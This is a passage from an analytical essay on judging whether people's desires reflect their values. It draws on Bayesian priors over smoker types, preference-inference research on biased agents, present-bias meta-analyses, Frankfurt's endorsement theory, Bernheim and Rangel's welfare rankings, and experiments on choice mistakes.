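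Under these criteria, two men could have the same sexual desires, and a psychiatrist would diagnose only the one who rejected them. The manual acknowledged that this rejection could come from negative social attitudes the patient had absorbed, but it named the disorder after his sexuality, not those attitudes. It had no corresponding diagnosis for heterosexual people who wished they were gay.

The American Psychiatric Association removed the diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality in 1987. It said the category had led some people to think homosexuality itself was a disorder, and that clinicians and researchers had rarely used it. It also noted that almost all homosexual people in the United States first went through a phase in which their homosexuality was ego-dystonic. The manual still listed marked distress about sexual orientation as an example in a residual category.

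People sometimes reject a desire and later accept it, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats rejection as proof that a desire is not a value. Suppose a gay man rejects his sexuality at twenty and accepts it by thirty-five. An observer who asked him only at twenty might conclude that his sexuality was an obstacle to the life he wanted. An observer who asked him again at thirty-five could conclude instead that the rejection had been the obstacle. Desires about one's own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, can also result from pressure or error.

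### Discovery or adaptation

People also come to reject desires that they once endorsed. A seventeen-year-old may be proud of smoking and resent anyone who tries to stop him, but at forty wish that he had never started. An observer who treats the latest opinion as the right one, both here and in the case of the gay man, assumes that people's opinions of their desires improve with time. The observer would conclude that the gay man had discovered that he valued something he had rejected, and that the smoker had discovered that he did not value something he had embraced.

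They may instead be adjusting to what they can't change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined preferences like those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called a preference adaptive if a person comes to think less of an option because it is out of reach, without realising this is why. Elster did not object to people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, since they know what they are doing.

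This worry applies both when people accept a desire and when they reject one. A gay man may stop wishing to be straight because he can't be. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times may decide that he enjoys smoking, and one who has managed to quit may insist that he never enjoyed it. If Emily leaves chemistry, she may tell herself that it was always dull.

Later gratitude is open to the same doubt. Ostapiuk recounts an example that the economist Thomas Schelling took from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg and begs not to have the stump burned, but his crew hold him down while the blacksmith burns it. Afterwards, he seems glad to be alive. Schelling pointed out that a man in this position would thank his crew when he was no longer in pain or expecting any, and concluded that he himself did not know whether the hour of agony was worth it.

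Elster suggested distinguishing learning from adaptation by seeing what happens when the missing option becomes available. People who have learned something about the two options should keep their new ranking, while people who have merely adapted should change it back. If a smoker says he is happy to smoke but immediately accepts a treatment that makes quitting easy, he was probably resigned to smoking. Nobody can offer a gay man a comparable choice about his orientation, but social pressure varies. If people stop rejecting their homosexuality when they move somewhere more tolerant, that is evidence that their rejection was an adaptation to the pressure.

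It also helps to know what each opinion is based on. At seventeen, the smoker knew what cigarettes were like, but by forty he has also learned what it is like to be unable to quit. Emily has tried chemistry, but if she has never tried another career, she knows only one side of the comparison. An observer can also check people's accounts of the past. An ex-smoker who says he never enjoyed a cigarette may be contradicting what he said at the time. He could say that he enjoyed smoking but that it wasn't worth it without distorting the past.

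None of these facts is conclusive. A man who has spent thirty years in prison may refuse release because prison has made him afraid of the outside, so someone can keep a preference when a lost option returns even if the preference doesn't reflect anything he has learned. And a runner who takes up chess after an injury may go back to running when she recovers, even though she valued chess while she played it. An observer must also decide which experiences teach people about their options and which only change what they want. This is especially hard for heroin use or religious conversion, because people who have been through either often disagree with those who haven't about whether it taught them something or only changed their desires.

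## What a prior from the population concludes

If Sam's own history doesn't show whether drinking serves his values, an observer could start from a prior based on other drinkers. Insurers do something similar when they use other drivers' accident records to set a new driver's premium.

### From many smokers to one

The observer begins with a list of types of people. Each type combines certain values with certain biases and makes up a share of the population, written P(type). For each type, the observer also needs a model of choice. This gives the probability that someone of that type would make the choices on record, written P(choices | type). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that this particular person belongs to the type:

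P(type | choices) = P(choices | type) × P(type) / P(choices)

P(choices) is the probability of those choices averaged over the whole population. A type becomes more probable if its members are more likely than the average person to choose as this person did.

Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers are like Ben and 20 per cent are like Ann. A new smoker buys cigarettes when the price is below 2 and never when it is above 2. Both types would do the same, so the probability that she is like Ben stays at 80 per cent, however many receipts the observer collects.

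An advance order is more informative. Suppose the observer offers her a free cigarette for tomorrow, and assumes that smokers like Ben decline such offers with probability 0.9 and smokers like Ann with probability 0.2. The probabilities are not 1 and 0 because Ben might accept without thinking, and Ann might decline because she will be on a plane tomorrow.

| | Like Ben | Like Ann |
|---|---|---|
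| Share of all smokers | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of declining | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Share of all smokers who are of this type and decline | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Share of those who decline | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Share of those who accept | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The probability that she is like Ben rises to about 95 per cent if she declines and falls to 33 per cent if she accepts.

An observer who doesn't know the shares can estimate them from many people's choices, then use the estimate to judge each person. Statisticians call this hierarchical inference. If 76 out of 100 smokers decline the offer, then 80 per cent of them are probably like Ben, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The answer depends on the assumed probabilities. If smokers like Ann declined half the time, the estimated share like Ben would be only 65 per cent.

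Researchers usually let beta vary continuously across people instead of sorting them into two types. Someone who has made only a few informative choices then gets an estimate close to the population average, while someone who has made many gets one that depends mostly on her own choices.

### Why 80 per cent may not justify stepping in

Even if four smokers in five are like Ben, a helper could do harm by taking their cigarettes away. Judged by what each person would choose in advance, losing a free cigarette makes Ben better off by 0.4 and Ann worse off by 2. The average effect is

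0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.08

so the helper should leave the cigarettes alone. Taking them away would help on average only if more than 83 per cent of smokers were like Ben.

The helper can do better by offering the choice a day ahead and withholding tomorrow's cigarette only from those who decline it. This gains 0.4 for each of the 72 per cent of smokers who are like Ben and decline, and loses 2 for each of the 4 per cent who are like Ann and decline. The average gain over all smokers is about 0.21.

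The price of a cigarette also affects the average gain. If a cigarette costs 1 and the smoker keeps the money when the helper blocks the purchase, Ben gains 1.4 and Ann loses 1. The average gain is then 0.92, although the prior hasn't changed. The helper therefore needs to know how much each type would gain or lose, as well as how common each type is.

These sums all use the advance ranking. Under the ranking that Ann and Ben have at the moment of smoking, losing a free cigarette makes each of them worse off by 2, so taking it away would not be justified whatever the share of Bens in the population.

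### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gave an early demonstration of the method. Its program infers what a simulated person likes from the route she walks to lunch. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. The types differ in how much they like each place, how noisy their choices are and which places they believe are open. Some types are hyperbolic discounters, either naive or sophisticated. Each meal brings some pleasure at once and some later, so hyperbolic discounters can find doughnuts most tempting from close by.

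One walker takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was slightly nearer. The program infers that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive about temptation. If she was naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Another walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated person would.

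In one test, the same person eats doughnuts on two days and reaches the café on a third, by the longer route. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This figure rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy choices a lower prior probability. A program that left out time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the day at the café only as noise.

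The program can detect temptation because a route contains more information than a receipt. Receipts from the three lunches would have shown only that she bought doughnuts twice. Her routes show a choice made in advance (setting out for the café), a choice made on the spot (going into the doughnut shop), and a small sacrifice to avoid a later choice (taking the long way round).

Evans and colleagues gave every value within a chosen range the same prior probability rather than estimating the prior from a population, so the figure of 0.59 partly reflects the ranges they chose. They show how to reason from types to individuals, but do not establish how common each type is.

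People also judged the same walks in two experiments. In one, 120 participants scored possible explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-scoring explanation was giving in to temptation for the first walk and avoiding temptation for the second. But these participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker was well informed. In the other experiment, 71 participants had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than plain preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open.

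Another 50 participants saw the three days of lunches, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that most people would agree. But it does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, because anyone who did would have picked the doughnuts.

### Learning the errors from data

Evans and colleagues had to tell their program which biases to consider. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. Because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also made one of two other assumptions. The first is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the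 tasks and can learn the planner from those. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the observer can start with an optimal planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour.

They tested both versions on simulated agents moving around small grids, where seven squares brought rewards or penalties. Some agents had no bias. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a helper would earn by planning perfectly for the reward function the method had inferred.

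Averaged over all the agents, the helper earned 89.5 per cent of the available reward when the observer had learned the planner from known rewards, and 86.4 per cent when the observer had started from an optimal planner. It earned less when the observer assumed noisy rationality (79.7 per cent) or perfect rationality (67.0 per cent).

The learned planners were neural networks, which plan only approximately. An exact planner scored 98.1 per cent for an agent with no bias or noise, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. That is true for agents who fit the exact planner's assumptions, but the exact planner did very badly with some noisy agents and averaged only 71.9 per cent overall.

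They also measured how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the grid's walls changed. The table gives the results for naive agents without noise.

| How the observer infers the reward | Moves predicted correctly | Share of available reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learns planner and reward together, with no starting assumption | 71.1% | 2.6% |
| Learns them together, starting from an optimal planner | 61.8% | 87.5% |
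| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 58.6% | 91.1% |
| Uses an exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 24.9% | 96.1% |

The method that best predicted these agents' moves learned almost nothing useful about what they wanted. Without a starting assumption, training can fit behaviour better by adjusting the planner and the reward function in any combination, even ones where the reward function is meaningless. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that an observer has found someone's values.

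The same caution applies to newer and much larger models of human choice. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. Such a model might predict that Ben will smoke today's cigarette and decline tomorrow's, but an observer would still have to decide which choice reflects his values.

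*Supervised Reward Inference* also starts from tasks with known rewards, and both approaches can fail if people make different errors in different tasks. Shah and colleagues consider this likely, because people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem. Their agents were simulated and each had the same bias in every task, so their results don't show how well their approach would work on people.

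### When the right type is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the types the observer has thought of. If none of those types has the person's real bias, the observer has to treat the person's behaviour as evidence for something else, usually a strange set of values. Statisticians call a model that leaves out the true type misspecified.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. He has underestimated how long the work will take, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer who allows only for random errors might infer that he likes losing sleep trying to meet deadlines that he then misses. An observer who allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues joke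 that a helper might then delete the draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

Suppose Finn gets the same pleasure from a cigarette as Ben does, 7.6, and has no present bias, but believes that the harm is 5.6 when it is really 8. He smokes at any price below 2, as Ann and Ben do. He also orders tomorrow's free cigarette, because he thinks the pleasure outweighs the harm. An observer who assumes that every smoker is like either Ann or Ben takes this as evidence that Finn is like Ann. The probability that he is like Ben falls from 80 to 33 per cent after one order and to 6 per cent after a second. The observer thus becomes more confident of the wrong answer as the data accumulate, since each cigarette leaves Finn worse off by 0.4, just as it does Ben.

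Adding "misinformed" to the list would help only if the observer had evidence that could separate Finn from Ann, such as their answers to a question about the risks of smoking. Listing every possible error would be impractical, and a longer list would allow more explanations of the same choices.

A person's error can reveal more about her preferences than rational behaviour would, if the observer knows what the error is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her move reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. An observer who wrongly thought the optimist was rational would misread her move, perhaps concluding that she didn't mind falling.

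### How present-biased people are

Most observers list present bias as a bias, and many experiments have tried to measure it. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated an average beta of 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for consumable rewards such as food.

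Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, analyzed only experiments in which people divided rewards or work between an earlier and a later date. They found an average beta of 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort, depending on the statistical method. Most of their corrections for selective reporting gave an effort beta between 0.90 and 0.93, but one raised it to 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias. Only nine of their studies measured effort, so a prior for effort should be fairly wide.

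An observer's choice among these averages can determine whether they think smoking is a mistake. A smoker with a cutoff price of 2 and a harm of 8 gains 8 × beta − 6 from a free cigarette.

| Source of beta | Beta | Gain from a free cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Money (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.938 | 1.5 |
| Effort (Imai and colleagues, midpoint of 0.88 to 0.91) | 0.895 | 1.2 |
| Rewards other than money (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.750 | 0.0 |

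With the beta for money, smoking looks clearly worthwhile. With the beta for other rewards, the smoker breaks even, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.9 to a gain of about 0.9. Cigarettes are more like food than money, so the last row is probably the best guide, but it doesn't settle whether smoking is worthwhile.

To judge an individual, an observer also needs to know how people differ, and these averages give little information about that. If everyone had a beta of 0.94, every smoker with these numbers would gain from smoking. If a fifth of people had a beta of 0.7 and the rest had none of the bias, the average would be the same, but a fifth of these smokers would be like Ben. Offering advance orders would be useful only in the second population.

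Published results vary widely. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), an earlier version of the 2025 analysis, 57 per cent of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36 per cent showed no clear bias and 7 per cent showed the opposite, extra weight on the future. But much of this variation may come from differences between the experiments. The 2021 version found stronger present bias among adults in general than among students, and among people who received bank transfers than among those who received cash.

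Even a good estimate of a person's beta for one kind of choice may not apply to her other choices. In an experiment with Chinese high-school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found only a moderate correlation between a student's present bias for money and for food. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. A smoker holding a cigarette can be sure of the pleasure, so a beta from an experiment with uncertain rewards might make her look more consistent than she is.

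### A bias that everyone shares

Data from other people are most useful when people differ in their biases. Suppose an observer knows that two groups of smokers get the same pleasure of 10 from a cigarette and face the same harm of 8, and that the first group has no present bias. The first group's cutoff price is then 2. If the second group's is 4.4, the observer can infer that its beta is 0.7, because that beta reduces the felt harm from 8 to 5.6.

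If everyone's beta is 0.7, there is no unbiased group to compare them with. A country of Bens would leave the same receipts as a country of Anns, so collecting receipts from more people would be no better than watching one smoker for longer. The 80 per cent in the prior must therefore come from something other than spot choices: advance choices, what people say about themselves, or somebody's judgement that most smokers are making a mistake.

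Experiments on present bias need advance choices for comparison, as Cheung (2024) explains in *Time Preference*. A prior built on these experiments therefore assumes that the advance ranking is the right one.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results may mislead. Eight in ten American smokers say they want to stop, but they may not all be like Ben. Clara, the consistent planner, might well say the same, although quitting would leave her worse off than carrying on. Some questions detect present bias better than others. Cheung cites a German survey item, "I live for today and do not think about tomorrow", which predicted people's choices when the earlier payment was immediate but not when both payments were in the future. By contrast, people's ratings of their own general impatience correlated at only 0.15 with their impatience in a paid experiment.

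That leaves people's judgements of one another. Armstrong and Mindermann observed that people largely agree about one another's errors, and this agreement might supply the missing premise. There is good reason to trust it in the case of temptation, because someone judging Ben's smoking is not usually craving a cigarette herself. Even if everyone is present-biased when tempted, people can still recognise the bias in others, since most people judge when they are not tempted, much as Ben does when he declines tomorrow's order.

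The experiments by Evans and colleagues support this reply only in part. Participants favoured temptation as an explanation once they knew what the walker usually liked and that she was well informed, but without that background they more often thought of other explanations. The walkers were also imaginary and had no real preferences, so the results show how people explain behaviour but not whether their explanations are accurate. Agreement about doughnuts may not extend to harder cases, such as the risky choices for which Bernheim and colleagues' three methods gave conflicting results.

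Distance doesn't help with errors that people also make when they judge others. If nobody knows that smoking causes cancer, Finn's friends will see nothing wrong with his ordering a cigarette for tomorrow. The same is true of prejudice, since if someone despises a desire in himself, his neighbours probably despise it too.

### What the prior implies for each case

Population evidence suggests that errors are common in addiction. Many young smokers wrongly predict that they will quit, and people show more present bias about food and similar rewards than about money. But if the observer knows only that someone smokes, she could easily be like Ann or Clara, and taking her cigarettes away could harm her more than it would help Ben. The prior supports offers that take little effort and that she can refuse, such as a chance to decide today about tomorrow's cigarettes, and the observer would learn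 more from her answer than from any of the population figures.

The prior is more reassuring about procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin's worker puts off her seven hours of work only if her beta is below 0.875 (7/8). The average beta for effort is slightly above that, so a typical person would do the work on time, but only narrowly. If the worker puts it off, she may be more present-biased than most people, or she may have a reason the observer doesn't know about, such as a sick child. A single delay caused by a beta of 0.9 can't do much harm, because someone with that beta would do the work now if waiting made it more than about 11 per cent worse. But a naive person may make the same small mistake many times, so a long series of delays deserves more concern than a single one. The observer shouldn't conclude from either that she doesn't care about the task.

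The smartphone study in Würzburg gives a rough prior for akrasia. Its results imply that when someone acts on an everyday desire, there is about a 15 per cent chance that she tried to resist it. An observer who sees a stranger open a bottle of wine should therefore assume, until he hears otherwise, that the stranger is content to drink it. Sam has told his friend that he thinks it best to abstain, which is much stronger evidence than the prior. The prior can't show whether Sam can stop, because the study's participants reported whether they resisted, not whether they could have.

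The method does worst when a whole society misjudges a desire. According to the American Psychiatric Association, almost all gay Americans at first rejected their own sexuality. An observer who surveyed gay men during that phase would have formed a strong prior that any gay man's desire was an error. Surveying more of them would have strengthened that prior, and asking their neighbours would have seemed to confirm it. A survey of men who had come to accept their sexuality would have produced the opposite prior.

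An observer can't use Bayes' rule to choose between those two groups. The observer has to decide whose opinion of the desire to trust before calculating anything, and the prior was supposed to provide that answer. Huck's neighbours would have called his protection of Jim a weakness, and a helper who based a prior on their opinions would have corrected it.

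## What endorsement tests conclude

An observer who can't decide whose opinion of a desire to trust could use an endorsement test, which lets the person who has the desire judge it. The test would count Huck's low opinion of himself but not his neighbours' opinions.

### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) imagined three people addicted to the same drug. All three crave it and take it, but they differ in their second-order desires.

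The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is glad to be moved by his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if a desire to abstain ever took over, he would do whatever was necessary to get his desire for the drug back. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them moves him.

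A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire to be moved to act by a particular desire. The term is narrower than "second-order desire" because a person can want to feel a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who hopes to understand his patients better might want to crave a drug but not to take it, so giving him the drug would not serve his values.

On this test, the drug is among the willing addict's values but not the unwilling addict's, even if neither could stop. A craving can be both irresistible and welcome, so evidence of compulsion doesn't settle what someone values. The test gives no answer for the wanton, because he neither endorses nor rejects his craving.

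Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked why it should settle a conflict among the others. Sam might want his wish for a clear head to win, but also wish that he cared less about clear heads. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire decisively, after which further questions about it no longer arise for her. That describes how people stop questioning a desire, but they can stop too early.

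### What the question has to specify

A helper using the test has to ask somebody an actual question, and the answer may depend on when the helper asks. The table shows what Ann and Ben would say about a free cigarette if they considered only what was still to come.

| When the helper asks | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Approves (10 against 8) | Disapproves (7.6 against 8) |
| With the cigarette in hand | Approves (10 against 8) | Approves (7.6 against 5.6) |
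| The day after, with only the harm ahead | Disapproves | Disapproves |

If Ann also counted yesterday's pleasure in full, she would approve on the last day as well. The same doubt applies to Ahab's gratitude to his crew. Requiring the person to be calm doesn't help, since Ben is calm both the day before and the day after.

The helper also has to decide how much the person should know. Finn approves of his smoking because he underestimates the harm. Once he learns the truth, he will turn down a free cigarette both in advance and on the spot, because he has no present bias. The test works well here because Finn lacks only a fact that someone can tell him.

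Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which long-term heroin users put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Users who had recently had enough of the drug offered significantly less than users who were short of it, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin take this as a sign that even experienced users underrate a craving when they don't have one. The price difference doesn't show which group judged more accurately, but if Kőszegi and Rabin are right, a test that accepts only calm judgements may exclude informed ones made during a craving.

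Finally, the helper has to say what the alternative is. Clara would be best off if she had never smoked, but now that she does, quitting would be worse for her than carrying on. She says yes when asked whether she would rather be a person who had never smoked, but no when asked whether she wants to quit. Both answers are honest, but the first gives a helper no reason to take her cigarettes away. Many wishes are likewise for a result without the hardship of reaching it.

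### Ranking options only where choices agree

Economists have mostly preferred to look for endorsement in choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which appeared as a journal article in 2009, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They write this as

x P* y

and require it to hold in every situation that counts. A situation consists of a set of options and what they call an ancillary condition. This is a feature of the choice that may affect what the person does but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as which option is the default.

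Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a feature is ancillary by imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. A car's colour belongs to the option because a red car is red whoever picks it. The description "chosen by Ben while holding the cigarette" no longer applies if someone else chooses for Ben, so they treat the time of the choice as ancillary.

The table shows which prices lead to a ranking, assuming that the day before and the moment of smoking both count and that any price is paid on delivery.

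| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking ranks above not smoking | Price below 2 | Only if someone pays him more than 0.4 |
| Not smoking ranks above smoking | Price above 2 | Price above 2 |
| Neither ranks above the other | No range of prices | From a payment of 0.4 to a price of 2 |

The tax that raises the price from 1 to 2.50 stops both Ann and Ben from smoking. Economists measure such a change by the payment that would compensate for it, which for Ann is exactly 1. Ben would have to be paid more than 1 to be better off by both of his rankings, and charged more than 1.40 to be worse off by both. Between those amounts, Bernheim and Rangel's method does not determine whether he is better or worse off, but it does show how much of the disagreement about him depends on which ranking one follows.

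Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, so a helper who makes one improvement after another can't end up back at the start. They also prove that no other ranking decides more cases without overruling some choice that counts. The drawback of this deference is that nobody can improve on a choice that counts. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour, but buys nothing when the shop offers thirty flavours. They accept that either buying strawberry jam or buying nothing could be best for him.

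The method can rank few options when present bias extends over many short periods. Suppose someone has a beta of 0.95 and a delta of practically 1, and makes a new choice each day. On the long-run view, a reward a month away is better than one today if it is any larger at all. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, it would have to be about 4.7 times as large to count as better, and a reward a year away more than 100 million times as large. This is because they count every possible sequence of decisions. In some sequences, she could swap the reward each day for a slightly smaller one available at once, and since she foresees all the later swaps, she would accept very little today. They conclude that the method may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

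### Choosing between one's own choices

Bernheim and Rangel reject the natural idea of letting Ben decide which of his choices should count. He would have to decide before the cigarette was in his hand, so this would be another choice made at a distance, and it couldn't settle whether such choices are better guides than choices made in the moment. Some would say that distance protects Ben from temptation, and others that he can only appreciate a cigarette properly when he is about to smoke it. If a helper gave the new choice special authority, someone could ask for a further choice to justify that, and so on without end. Watson found much the same problem in Frankfurt's theory.

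Bernheim and Rangel would instead treat a choice as suspect, and exclude it, if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps into the path of a car coming from the right. He meant to cross the street but didn't know the car was coming. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person contradicts in situations that are not suspect.

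They apply the definition to addiction using their earlier theory that cues produce an exaggerated forecast of how good a drug will be. If the theory is right, choices made near those cues rest on faulty information, and a helper should go by the choices the person made elsewhere. This would settle Ben's case if he smokes because of a false forecast. But if he forecasts correctly and just cares less about later harm, he has misunderstood nothing, and this argument gives no reason to exclude his spot choice.

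They also propose excluding plans that a person makes in stages and keeping those she settles all at once. For ordinary saving and spending decisions, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the beginning. This supports the long-run view, but partly by default, because her later selves could object only by saying what they would have wanted to happen in the past. Nobody can choose the past, so choices provide no evidence of those preferences.

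### Using one error to read another choice

Kőszegi and Rabin are more willing to overrule choices, as long as the analyst states the assumptions this requires. For example, an observer who knows about the gambler's fallacy can work out which offers are good for the woman who bets on tails after three heads, even when she would pick the wrong one.

Coin A is the one that has just come up heads three times. She thought tails was due, so she chose the bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Coin B is new, and the smaller prize in each bet is a dollar less: $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or $84 on heads and $120 on tails. She doesn't think either side of coin B is due, so she takes the first bet. Both coins give her an even chance of $120, but otherwise she gets $85 with coin A and $89 with coin B, so coin B is better for her. If she could choose between the coins, she might well choose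 A, because the sums offered are larger and she thinks she can predict it. An endorsement test that only asked her which coin she wanted would fail, but one that first convinced her that past flips don't affect the next one would probably succeed.

Kőszegi and Rabin admit that a determined theorist could drop their assumption about how a gambler values money and say that she just enjoys betting on tails after three heads. They prefer to call the bet a mistake because that explanation also predicts what she will do in new situations. This is a good reason to choose one assumption over another, but an assumption is still needed, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

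Kőszegi and Rabin also describe someone who always shares with others when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and would be happier if she never had the chance. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so the obvious way to find out is to ask her. Several surveys have asked smokers a similar question.

### What smokers say about having started

In a study published in 2004, Fong and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90 per cent agreed that, if they had to do it over again, they would not have started smoking, and the share hardly differed between countries. Nayak and colleagues found a lower figure, about 72 per cent, in an American survey from 2014.

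These answers are weaker evidence that smoking is a mistake than they seem, because Clara could give the same answer. In the version of her story where she starts during a bad year, starting is worthwhile overall, although it leaves her worse off in every later year. She agrees that she would not start again if she thinks about her life as it is now, but disagrees if she imagines going through the bad year again. She could read the survey question either way.

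Some smokers may also say they regret smoking because they think others expect it. Fong and colleagues found that regret was more common among smokers who felt that their families and society disapproved of smoking. Those smokers may have been trying to please the interviewer, but disapproval can also make smoking worse for the smoker, in which case the regret may be real. The 2014 survey was online, and people may find it easier to say they have no regrets when there is no interviewer. This might explain part of the gap between the two figures, though the surveys were also a decade apart.

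A fair reply to the charge that regret is only talk is that, in the survey by Fong and colleagues, smokers who had made more attempts to quit were more likely to express regret. At least some of those who express regret have therefore also gone through the unpleasantness of trying to quit.

Even if we take all the regret at face value, it is regret about starting. That is a good reason to make it harder for sixteen-year-olds who don't smoke to start, since nine in ten smokers wish they hadn't. It is a much weaker reason to restrict people who already smoke, because they would have to break a habit as well as go without cigarettes.

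### Showing people their own inconsistent choices

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested endorsement with money at stake, unlike a survey whose answers have no financial consequences. The experiment gave 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, abstract rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to also choose A over C. For each rule, participants could either let it determine a choice for them or make the choice themselves. If a participant selected the rule and the experimenters drew that decision for payment, the rule determined which lottery the participant received.

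The six rules were standard axioms of decision theory, and on average about 85 per cent of participants adopted each one. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of every axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10 per cent adopted those, so most people were not just accepting every rule they were offered.

The participants then chose between actual lotteries. Adopting an axiom evidently didn't help them follow it. Those who had adopted one broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

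Finally, the experimenters showed people each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. People could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The table shows how people handled the conflicts. In the few remaining cases, they changed both the rule and the choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule.

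| | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Their reverses, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the laboratory, people who made revisions usually kept the axiom and changed their lottery choices. With the reversed rules, they more often dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original lottery choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They assume that the revised choices are better evidence of what people want, because people made them after seeing the rule and its consequences side by side.

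Online participants who had adopted the reverse of independence were just as ready to change their lotteries to fit it as those who had adopted independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that online participants made noisier decisions, and they found that people who understood the instructions better were more likely to adopt independence. Even so, a revision can't be proof of a mistake if people will also revise towards a rule that makes no sense.

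People with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking dropped the independence axiom more often than those with below-average scores. They resolved 30 per cent of conflicts by dropping the axiom and 27 per cent by changing their lottery choices, compared with 17 and 36 per cent for the below-average group. We might have expected the opposite pattern if careful thinking led people to accept independence.

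Nielsen and Rehbeck also point to work by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, who let students reconsider hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. On average, the reconsidered choices fitted the standard axioms better. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), there have been only a handful of such experiments, and all involve some "education" or "preaching". An experimenter who explains why a participant's choices break a rule draws attention to the rule, even if the wording is neutral.

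### Revising choices over time

The experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Benjamin and colleagues were about risk. Neither asked people which choice they stood by when one they had made in advance conflicted with one they had made on the day. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that researchers could use their method to study consistency over time.

Some experiments come close to testing endorsement. Barcellos and Carvalho (2012) asked people to divide $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on the later one. They first told a randomly chosen group about self-control problems. That group chose later payments 8 to 16 per cent larger than the others did. This suggests that knowing about present bias changes what people choose, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they regarded a more impatient choice as an error. The informed group may also have taken the information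 as a hint about what to choose.

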